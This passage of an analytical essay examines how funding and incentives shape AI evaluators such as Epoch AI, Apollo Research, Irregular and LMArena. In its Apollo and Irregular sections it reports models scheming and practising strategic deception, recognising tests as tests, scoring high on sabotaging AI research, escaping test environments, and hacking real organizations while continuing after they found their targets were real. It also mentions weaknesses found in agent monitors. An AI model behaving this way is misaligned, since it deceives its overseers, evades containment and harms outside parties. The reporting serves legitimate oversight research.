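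Epoch's full arrangement with OpenAI became public within about ten weeks of the benchmark's launch, because more than 60 mathematicians had worked on the benchmark and one person close to the project was annoyed enough to write about the arrangement. When a secret involves that many people, the chance of exposure is much higher than the one in five assumed in the invented example. A researcher who quietly dropped an awkward result from a spreadsheet would be less likely to be caught.

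Epoch's gain from FrontierMath was probably modest. A commenter on LessWrong used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned, so the estimate may be too high. If OpenAI paid those costs plus a 20 percent profit, Epoch gained between $80,000 and $400,000, plus any benefit from having OpenAI use its benchmark.

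On the other side, Coefficient's main grant in 2024 was $4.1 million. If we treat that as a year's income, the same assumptions as before give a franchise value of $2 million to $3 million. With the invented example's one-in-five chance of exposure and loss of half the franchise, the bond is $200,000 to $300,000. These numbers are too rough to show which side of the bargain was larger, but the two are about the same size. If Epoch's leaders had thought only about money, they would have had no clear reason to refuse OpenAI's terms.

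### Errors in two problems out of five

The second test concerned accuracy. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. The hardest tier fell from 50 problems at its launch in July 2025 to 43.

That is an alarming share for a test whose main selling point was expert authorship. How much the errors distorted earlier scores depends on their type. A badly worded question may still have the right answer attached, but if the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If every error had been in the answer key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the old edition.

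Readers could reasonably call this careless, since they would have assumed somebody had checked the answers. It looks more serious than METR's correction of its time horizons three months earlier. Epoch's defense is that problems at the edge of mathematics are hard for anyone to check, and that it published the correction itself.

OpenAI may have helped with the revision. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its work for the company in 2026, but doesn't say whether the audit led to the revision. OpenAI had a reason to look for errors, because a wrong answer key can make its models look worse than they are, and it could see most of the solutions. If it did help, that would fit the earlier prediction that developers will expose findings that hurt them.

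### Funding before and after

The table shows Coefficient's grants alongside the work Epoch lists for frontier developers. The disclosure came in January 2025 and the revision in June 2026.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants | Listed work for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | None |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | None |
| 2024 | $4.1 million | Anthropic (pilot); in 2024/25, OpenAI (FrontierMath) and Google DeepMind (joint report) |
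| 2025 | $8.6 million | Google DeepMind and xAI (model evaluations) |
| 2026, to October | $26.1 million | OpenAI (data audit, answer verifier); Google DeepMind (co-mathematician) |

Three months after the disclosure, Coefficient gave $8.5 million, twice its grant of the previous April. A month before the $8.5 million grant, it had given $70,000 specifically for improvements to FrontierMath, so it knew about the benchmark and preferred to pay for repairs. After the 2026 revision, it gave $600,000 for computing in July and $22.7 million in October. Three individuals gave a total of $1.2 million in January 2025, the month of the disclosure, but Epoch doesn't give the day, and they may have decided before they heard about it. A LessWrong commenter had predicted that people would not trust Epoch in future, but if they did lose trust, the loss doesn't appear in the accounts.

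This one case can't show that f is close to zero, or that an evaluator can hide a sponsor without losing funding, because we don't know what Coefficient would have given if nothing had happened. If it had been planning a $12 million grant for April 2025 and cut it to $8.5 million, Epoch would have lost $3.5 million because of its secrecy, and the list would still show a doubling. Coefficient might also have settled the grant before January, or attached conditions to it that neither side has published. Funding for AI research was growing quickly in these years, which would raise the later grants whatever Epoch did. Separating these effects would require comparing Epoch with similar organizations that had no scandal, and there are very few.

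The late disclosure may also have made recruiting harder or more expensive for Epoch, which wouldn't show up in its list of funders. Epoch relies on mathematicians who could earn more doing something else, and some of them felt deceived.

Concealing a developer's role does not always ruin an evaluator that depends on a single donor. After Epoch's late disclosure, Coefficient kept funding it and OpenAI remained a client. Both had reasons to want Epoch repaired rather than closed. Coefficient had already spent $13.2 million building it, and OpenAI owned problems that were worth more if people trusted the benchmark.

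### The donors' shares in Anthropic

Coefficient's own funding raises a further difficulty, because Good Ventures, the foundation through which its main donors give, appears to own a large block of shares in Anthropic. Most of Coefficient's money has come from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient.

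Moskovitz confirmed the holding in a reply quoted by Protos, writing, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation," and adding that he and his wife got no personal benefit from them. He didn't say how large the holding is. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion, but it groups private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing doesn't show the holding's size either. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, it doesn't name investors who hold less than 5 percent and aren't selling.

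The size of the stake is therefore known only from press estimates. According to Protos, Forbes valued the shares at $500 million in 2025 and later estimated the holding at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. The two figures agree, since investors valued Anthropic at a little over $60 billion in early 2025 and 0.8 percent of that is about $500 million. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent would be worth $7.7 billion.

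That second figure is probably too high if the 0.8 percent dates from early 2025. Anthropic issued new shares in three large funding rounds after that, and each issue shrinks the stake of anyone who doesn't buy. Singh gives the amounts in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*: $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, $30 billion at $380 billion, and $65 billion at $965 billion. If those valuations include the new money, the rounds would have cut the 0.8 percent stake to about 0.64 percent, worth roughly $6 billion in May.

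Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. That round raised $124 million and valued Anthropic at $461 million, about a two-thousandth of its value in May 2026. How much of the round he bought, and how much he has kept, is not public. He matters less to Epoch than Moskovitz and Tuna do. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has largely financed, together supplied about 2.5 percent of the listed gifts.

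### The charge of September 2026

Bass (2026) based his accusation against METR on these shares. He wrote on September 14 that Good Ventures funds a network of organizations that includes METR's funders, and that many of these organizations would fail if Anthropic did. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll." El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also publicly questioned METR's ties to investors in Anthropic.

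The argument fits Epoch better than it fits METR, which names more than a dozen supporters. Good Ventures funds Coefficient, which provides nearly all the money donated to Epoch.

The replies answered only part of the criticism. Moskovitz addressed personal enrichment, but Bass's complaint was that a richer foundation can give more to its grantees. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. That correction is fair, but it makes little difference to an evaluator whose grants depend on the foundation's wealth. A commenter added that Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

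Bass's own case has a larger gap: he identified no finding that the money had distorted. It is also hard to see what finding could count against his theory, because he held both that evaluators can't risk damaging Anthropic and that alarming stories about AI are part of its business model. A reassuring report and a frightening one would then both serve the company. He also called the Anthropic shares the majority of the foundation's portfolio, but if their $7.7 billion is added to the $10.1 billion in the tax filing, they make up 43 percent of the total.

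A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. If Epoch published a result that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, a $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million, more than Coefficient has ever given Epoch. But all of the foundation's grantees would share that loss. Epoch has received about 0.7 percent of the roughly $7 billion that has passed through Coefficient, so its share would be around $500,000, probably spread over years. And 1 percent of Anthropic was almost $10 billion in May, so a benchmark score seems unlikely to reduce the company's value by that much.

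The more plausible danger is that Epoch's staff might soften a result because they expect the funder to object. Nobody has produced evidence that Coefficient has ever punished a grantee for criticizing Anthropic, and it has reason not to, since its grants for AI research accomplish little if people think it buys conclusions. Even so, Epoch can't rule out the danger on its own. It publishes its donors' names and the amounts they give, but only the donors can disclose their holdings.

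Selling the shares would end the financial tie, but Good Ventures may not be able to sell them soon. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that holders of more than 0.5 percent must keep their shares for up to a year after the November listing, although some can sell part of their holdings earlier. Both the 0.8 percent ceiling and the diluted figure of 0.64 percent exceed that threshold.

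More of the money for this kind of research may come from the same source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the next wave of donations depends on two stock market listings, which Semafor identifies as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Semafor also calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives. Gifts already made should be safe even if the industry collapses. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the view that nobody could claw back donations from legitimately earned shares, unlike grants from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Epoch's next grant has no such protection, and its own AI shares would probably fall at the same time as its main donor's.

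## Apollo Research: from charitable grants to shareholders

Coefficient Giving also helped start Apollo Research, an evaluator with offices in London and San Francisco. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. METR and Epoch AI are still charities, but in January 2026 Apollo began turning itself into a company with shareholders and software to sell. Its leaders can now lose their own money if a finding is discredited, though some of the companies they test could also become their customers.

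### Eighteen months on grants

Apollo Research launched in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, some starter funding and an estimated gap of $1.4 million in its first year's budget. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, handled donations on Apollo's behalf as its fiscal sponsor. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, covered the gap with a grant of $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). A second grant of $2,178,700 followed in May 2024 (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research — General Support*). Apollo had said at its launch that it could use another $7 million to $10 million effectively, and the two grants came to about half the lower figure.

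Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) described income from numerous foundations and donors, and from contracts with governments and frontier developers. On average, Apollo had kept about nine months of spending in reserve. It was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure grants, and fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from its leaders' technical work and management. It also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

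Apollo's nine-month reserve, like METR's, was small enough to strengthen the bond. But judging by the salaries, many of the staff could have earned more elsewhere, so k, the share of income above the next best use, was probably close to zero. Apollo also had no long-term funding commitments, so the money might stop even if Apollo was honest.

### The sale of shares

Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The venture capital firm 50Y led a seed round, an early sale of shares. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work and research.

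Apollo did not announce how much it raised, its valuation or how ownership is divided, and it has not published its revenue. Company records may not help much. Fortune (2026) used British filings to calculate that Geordie AI, a London start-up that sells security software for AI agents, was worth about $180 million. Apollo also has a British company, Apollo Research AI Ltd, but investors presumably bought shares in the public benefit corporation, an American legal form, and private American companies rarely have to publish accounts.

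The money from investors is for products. In *Apollo’s product vision* (2026), Apollo Research set out a plan to sell tools to developers and users of AI agents, starting with agents that write code. In February, Apollo introduced its monitoring software, Watcher, in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), a joint announcement with a networking company. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one part of Watcher follows agents as they work and blocks or redirects harmful actions, while another searches records of past work for failures. Apollo claims on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month for "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises". Watcher's revenue can't be calculated from that figure without a price per token.

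### What the owners could lose

Apollo's franchise value now belongs to its shareholders, and Geordie's funding rounds suggest how much Apollo's leaders could lose if they own part of it. Geordie raised $6.5 million in its seed round in September 2025 and $30 million in May 2026. Its $180 million valuation includes the new cash, which a scandal would not wipe out, so $150 million is a closer estimate of its franchise value. If Apollo had the same franchise value and its leaders owned 30 percent, their stake would be worth $45 million. With the invented example's one-in-five chance of exposure and loss of half the franchise, misreporting would cost them an expected $4.5 million. The expected loss would be much smaller at the seed stage. If Geordie's $6.5 million bought a fifth of the company, the business without the cash was worth $26 million, and the same calculation gives $780,000.

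Apollo's real figure could lie outside that range, but a stake of either size would give its leaders a stronger financial reason to be careful than METR's leaders have. The shares put more of the possible loss on the people who decide what to publish. Issuing them does not in itself increase future income, but V rises if investors' money builds a product that sells.

Founders can also sell their shares, which weakens the deterrent. They sometimes sell part of their holding when a company raises more money, and a founder who sells before a false finding comes to light keeps the proceeds. This matters most when the finding conceals a danger, which may take years to surface. Shares also deter little when a company is close to failing. Investors in start-ups usually get their money back before founders receive anything, so the founders' shares may already be worth nothing when a single contract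 could save the company.

It is also unclear how much of its software business Apollo would lose if one of its evaluations were discredited. A bank that uses Watcher can check its own agents' records to see whether Watcher catches failures, and may not care that Apollo got a finding about an OpenAI model wrong. But customers let Watcher read what their agents do, and they may not want to give that access to a company known for dishonesty.

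### Who buys the monitoring

Suppose a developer pays Apollo $1 million a year for evaluations, and an unwelcome finding has a one-in-four chance of driving it away. With k at 0.3 and r and h totaling 0.2, as in the invented example, that income has a franchise value of $1.5 million, and the expected cost of publishing is $375,000. If the developer also buys $5 million a year of monitoring, the franchise value of its business rises to $9 million and the expected cost to $2.25 million. The new income also strengthens the bond, but only by $750,000.

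If the $5 million comes from banks and manufacturers instead, the bond grows by the same $750,000 and the expected cost stays at $375,000. Software sales could therefore make Apollo either more or less independent of the developers it tests. The customers Apollo describes sound more like the banks and manufacturers, although it names none of them and gives priority to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage".

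Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists a pilot in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in auto mode, the Anthropic system that decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. In September 2026 Apollo did the same for OpenAI's equivalent, and it is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. Apollo doesn't say whether either company paid. Both monitors do much the same job as Apollo's Watcher, so the two developers are Apollo's competitors as well as its subjects and possible customers. A company that trusts auto mode has less need to buy Watcher, which gives Apollo a commercial reason to find fault with auto mode.

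In December 2024, after finding that several leading models could scheme, Apollo recommended that someone monitor the written reasoning of the most capable ones. It now sells a monitoring product, Watcher. The advice came more than a year before the product and may well be right, but each new report of misbehaving agents also helps advertise Watcher. The software business therefore gives Apollo a financial reason to find danger in AI agents generally, and to be gentle with any developer that might place a large order.

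### If a finding threatened a sale

Suppose Apollo is about to sell monitoring to a developer when its evaluators find something that the developer does not want published.

Apollo has reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January. One is held by the first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. The second mission seat will be added only when the board grows to six. Either way, mission directors would have a third of the votes, and the other directors could outvote them. A mission director could still resign and explain why in public, which would make exposure much more likely. But he would first have to hear about the finding, and boards don't normally read draft evaluations.

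The product team is separate from the research teams, so the people running a test need not be the people negotiating the sale. This separation does not extend to the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, whom Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product". Any evaluators who own shares, as start-up employees often do, would also gain from the sale.

Apollo bought the charity's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. This protected the donors who had funded the work, because insiders could otherwise have bought it for less than it was worth. The charity is to spend its remaining funds on its mission. The purchase would not affect a dispute over a new finding.

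Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules come closest to addressing the problem. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo promises not to accept work if the pay depends on the result or if the work would lead to a misrepresentation of its research. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. It does accept payment for the contracted work, and generally charges a fair market price. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

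Suppressing the finding would break the rule on misrepresentation, but the other rules would not necessarily apply. A monitoring contract is neither a grant nor an investment, and the developer could decline to sign it without having tied an evaluator's pay to a result. The recusal rule clearly covers an employee who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers one who owns shares in Apollo when the developer is an Apollo customer. If it did, Apollo might have nobody left to run the test. Apollo published these rules two months before it announced the product business, and they would be stronger if they mentioned that business.

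### Was it a good trade?

Apollo argues that demand for its research and evaluations is growing quickly and that a charity would struggle to serve it at scale. It also expects safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. Its troubles in 2024 support part of this argument, since donors had not offered the steady funding it wanted and its salaries made hiring harder.

But Apollo was already selling evaluations to governments and developers under its charitable sponsor. A charity can't sell shares, and Apollo needed to sell them to build software. The argument from scale therefore explains Watcher better than it explains why the evaluators had to move into the same company. METR has since raised commitments of around $71 million as a charity, although Apollo could not have counted on such funding when it chose.

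Critics of OpenAI's restructuring raised an objection that also applies to Apollo. Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?* explains that the law requires a public benefit corporation to balance profit against its mission, whereas attorneys general can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose. Apollo's directors may turn down a profitable sale to protect a finding, but they may also decide that the sale serves the mission better because the income will pay for more research. Investors will eventually want to sell their shares, perhaps to a developer, and after such a sale Apollo would no longer be an outside evaluator of that company.

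So far Apollo has kept publishing findings unfavourable to developers. The list in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* includes a May 2025 finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 practised strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In February 2026, just after the change, Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. In May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Anthropic still took part in the monitoring pilot, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to have six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months. This is mildly encouraging, but the list leaves out anything Apollo chose not to publish,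 and no known finding has yet put a large software contract at risk.

Apollo has also made evaluations a lower priority in its scheming research than the study of how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Commercial pressure could push in the same direction, since a start-up with a product to sell has a strong incentive to assign its best engineers to that product.

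### Why R, h and k stay open

R cannot be set for Apollo because the two Open Philanthropy grants are only part of its early income, and no public source shows what it has earned since the seed round.

Rough guesses are possible for h and k. A young company with a new product is more likely to fail than a charity with METR's support, so h might be between 0.1 and 0.3. The uncompetitive salaries of 2024 suggest a k near zero, but shares may have raised it, and METR's range of 0 to 0.3 is as good a guess as any. With k at 0.1 and h at 0.2, each $1 million of yearly income would have a franchise value of $400,000. The most favorable values in these ranges would raise that to $2 million, and the least favorable would reduce it to zero.

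Those figures assume that income stays flat, but seed investors expect growth. If income grew by 30 percent a year for as long as the company survived, the $400,000 would become $10 million. Companies rarely sustain that rate for long, but growth matters more to Apollo's franchise value than anything in its past accounts. The most useful figure Apollo has not published is the price that 50Y and the other investors paid, because it would show how much growth they expected.

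## Irregular and LMArena: investor-backed evaluators whose work was publicly faulted

Investors' valuations of two other evaluators are public. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well AI models can hack, was valued at about $450 million in September 2025. LMArena, a San Francisco company that ranks models by users' votes, was valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026. Critics have found serious fault with both firms on known dates, but neither firm's value can be compared before and after the criticism to estimate f, the share of franchise value that disgrace destroys. Irregular's only known valuation came before the criticism, and both of LMArena's came after.

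### What investors were paying for

Irregular (2025) announced on September 17 that Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures and others had invested $80 million, and said it had "millions" in annual revenue. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, $30 million and then about $50 million. The valuation is less certain because Brandom (2025), in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, attributed it to one unnamed source close to the deal.

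A valuation is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares. As with Geordie AI, any new cash must be subtracted. If Irregular's $450 million valuation includes the $80 million in new cash, the business itself was valued at $370 million. Suppose its revenue was $5 million, which is a guess at what "millions" means. With the values from the invented example (k of 0.3, and r and h totaling 0.2), the formula gives a franchise value of $7.5 million, or about 2 percent of the $370 million.

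Most of the rest is hoped-for growth. If Irregular's revenue grew by 20 percent a year for as long as the firm survived, V would be $50 million, and at just over 23 percent it would reach $370 million. Some of this growth belongs in V, because a firm that loses its reputation also loses its growth prospects. But the price reflects the hopes of the highest bidders, and venture investors expect most of their companies to disappoint.

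The growth may also come from something other than testing. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told TechCrunch that much economic activity would soon take place between people and AI systems, or between AI systems, and that existing security measures would break in many places. A company that sold security for these interactions could have thousands of customers who, like the buyers of Apollo's Watcher, might not care much about a discredited test.

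Headline valuations also overstate the value of founders' shares because they don't account for the newest investors' right to be paid first. They leave out any premium that staff receive as salary, which makes them too low in that respect, but even $100,000 a year for each of 50 people would add only $25 million to V at the same rates. For a young firm like Irregular, the valuation is best treated as a ceiling.

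### Tests that reached real companies

According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular typically tests a model by telling it to attack a target, often in an isolated practice environment, and scoring its performance or techniques. In 2026, some of these environments turned out to be connected to the internet.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In one case, code from a model ran on 15 outside computers. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Irregular ran these tests with Anthropic. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying CNBC's reporting, adds that Irregular hosted the environment. On August 4, OpenAI reported that one of its models had compromised a real website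 during an Irregular test. A day later, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for its model's intrusion into another company's service.

In September, Google confirmed that intrusions had occurred during an Irregular test in May, and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) listed Google with the other three developers. Anthropic raised its total from three incidents to four on September 9, according to the timeline in Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an investigation hostile to Irregular.

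These incidents fall short of a discredited finding, because nobody has shown that Irregular misstated what a model could do. The fault was in how it ran the tests. Anyone who relied on an isolated test would have assumed that somebody had checked the isolation, so the lapse looks like carelessness. Irregular's defense, as Effort reports it, is that it didn't know it had given the models internet access. That is a better defense against a charge of dishonesty than against one of carelessness. Anthropic noticed the problem while reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and alerted Irregular, which then notified Meta.

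Irregular said little in public at first. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on August 7 whether any other clients had experienced the problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues." Google's confirmation the next month showed that at least one more client had. Irregular may not yet have known about the May test, or may have owed Google confidentiality, but readers learned of the fourth client only after the firm had declined to say whether there were others.

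On August 14, Irregular published an account of what went wrong and how it had responded. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) criticized the account for giving no total for attacks on real systems. It also repeated a criticism by Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that the account was heavy on "marketing spin."

### Why the clients stayed

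No developer is known to have ended its contract with Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with it on August 11, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). In September, Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief, told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and that its ties with them had grown stronger. That is the firm's own claim, and a developer could stop testing for weeks, or send Irregular less work next year, and still count as a client. Published estimates put its staff at about 35 in early August and 50 in late September. Because the estimates come from different sources, they don't prove that Irregular was hiring, but they don't suggest that it was collapsing either.

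This is surprising because the paying clients themselves were hurt, as in Klein and Leffler's model. They had to explain to the public why their models had broken into strangers' computers. If they stayed after that, they seem even less likely to leave an evaluator over a report that wrongly reassured the public but did the developer no harm.

A shortage of alternatives may explain their loyalty. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that few organizations have the skills for this work, naming METR and Apollo Research as others. Neither is an easy replacement, since METR takes no payment for assessing frontier models and Apollo is best known for studying scheming. Government testers have had trouble too. In the same week as Meta's report, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had acted against real software developers during one of the institute's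 own tests. Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies AI's attack capabilities, told The Indian Express that companies such as Irregular were necessary but needed better safeguards.

The clients also shared the blame. Anthropic described the open connection as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It also disclosed that in all four test runs of one incident, Claude eventually found evidence that its target was real and carried on. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could hardly claim to run safer tests by itself. A developer that publicly dismissed Irregular would have invited questions about its own supervision and its model's behavior.

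These explanations have different implications for f. If clients stayed because they had nowhere else to go, they might also stay with an evaluator that had lied, at least until competitors appeared. Shared blame would protect an evaluator in fewer cases. It would help one that had distorted a report at a client's request, because the client would also have something to hide, but a client that didn't know about the deception would want to distance itself quickly.

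The incidents could still cost Irregular money in court. Martin asked Irregular and the three developers whether any of the affected organizations were considering legal action, and none of the four answered. Damages would come on top of lost contracts, and the affected organizations, unlike Irregular's clients, have no reason to protect the firm.

### Publishing the best of 27

LMArena's critics objected to the scores it published, which brings its case closer to a discredited finding. The company grew out of Chatbot Arena, a project that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena then converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a fixed strength and that the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats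 the other. On the usual scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

where S_A and S_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning less than 52 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) combined several sources of data on Chatbot Arena, covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. It found that some developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see each one's score, and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Meta's total was 43 when a separate ranking for models that interpret images was included. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

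Publishing only the highest score exaggerates a model's strength even if every vote is honest. Each score reflects both the model's strength and some luck, and the highest of several scores has probably had good luck. Singh and colleagues write this as

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where β̂_k is the estimated strength of version k and N is the number of versions. The size of the gain depends on N and on how widely the scores are spread. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 50 about 2.2.

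Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from 10 versions needs a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 needs only about 27. LMArena put the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of 5.

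Much of the disagreement seems to be about which score gains to count. LMArena thinks developers have good reason to publish the stronger version when versions really differ, so its 11-point figure appears to reflect only luck. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also lets the versions differ in strength, which is closer to what developers do, but part of the resulting gain is then a real improvement, at least at pleasing Chatbot Arena's voters.

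Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on Chatbot Arena. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But a developer that can enter many versions and publish only the highest scorer is exploiting that noise. LMArena's better answer is that new votes after a model's release gradually remove the bias.

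LMArena also denied favoring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. It pointed out that it had helped test nine versions for Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking and employs most of the paper's authors. The paper discloses this interest. According to The Decoder, LMArena emphasized that only the publicly released model entered the ranking. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought this did not answer the complaint, which was that developers could choose which version to release after seeing all the scores.

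LMArena promised to state openly that developers could test multiple versions, to mark retired models, and to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

### Two funding rounds after the paper

Investors kept funding LMArena after the criticism. In May 2025, about a month after the paper appeared, the company raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to Bort (2026) in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. On January 6, 2026, it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026), which includes the new money, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

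The January round is better evidence than the May round, because investors in May may have agreed on terms before they saw *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of the January investors had also invested in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), so they had eight months to consider the criticism. By January, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had also accepted the paper.

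Even so, LMArena's rising valuation doesn't prove that it lost nothing, just as Coefficient's growing grants don't prove that for Epoch. If LMArena would have been worth $2 billion in January without the criticism, it lost 15 percent of that value, and if it would have been worth $3.4 billion, it lost half.

Revenue is a little more informative. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that LMArena's annualized revenue was $30 million in 2025 and $100 million in June 2026. At the invented example's rates, this would raise V from $45 million to $150 million. Some of the growth investors hoped for has therefore happened, but existing income still accounts for only a tenth of the $1.55 billion at which they valued the business, excluding their new cash.

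Readers of LMArena's ranking had reason to feel cheated, as did smaller developers that hadn't tested many versions of their models in private. The ranking didn't mislead the developers that pay for LMArena's service. A developer that can test many versions in private learns which one users prefer, which is useful even if the public ranking is slightly wrong. LMArena would lose its large customers only if the ranking lost so much credibility that a high place no longer helped them, or if visitors stopped voting. According to Sacra, the number of monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June.

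The payment terms may even discourage reform. According to Sacra, LMArena's revenue depends on how many evaluations, votes and prompts each customer uses, so a developer that tests 27 versions probably pays more than one that tests three. If the limit Singh and colleagues proposed applied to paid tests, it would cut LMArena's sales. In the formula, LMArena would then gain g from every extra version it allowed.

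### An evaluator without a scandal

Investors also funded evaluators that had faced no such criticism. Vals AI tests models on work in law, finance and other professions and keeps its test questions secret. On August 14, 2026, it raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to DoNews' *Vals AI获4000万美元A轮融资* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that Vals AI's revenue had grown eightfold compared with 2025 and its staff had grown from 8 to 25. Model developers pay for the tests, which co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to students paying to take the SAT.

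| | Irregular | LMArena | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80 million, announced September 2025 | $100 million in May 2025, $150 million in January 2026 | $40 million in August 2026, after a seed round |
| Valuation | $450 million | $600 million, then $1.7 billion | Not public |
| Revenue | "Millions" a year in 2025 | $30 million in 2025, $100 million in June 2026 (Sacra's estimates, annualized) | Eight times the 2025 figure |
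| Public criticism | July to September 2026 | April 2025 | No comparable episode |
| Priced rounds | Before the criticism | After the criticism | Not applicable |

Vals AI's growth supports the idea that all three firms benefited from a growing market. If demand for testing grows several-fold in a year, an evaluator can lose a third of its potential customers and still report record sales. LMArena's revenue a little more than tripled while Vals AI's rose eightfold, but the difference should not be attributed to the paper, because Vals AI started with eight employees and small firms can grow faster. Andreessen Horowitz also invested in LMArena's January round, so at least one investor backed both an evaluator that had been through a scandal and one that had not.

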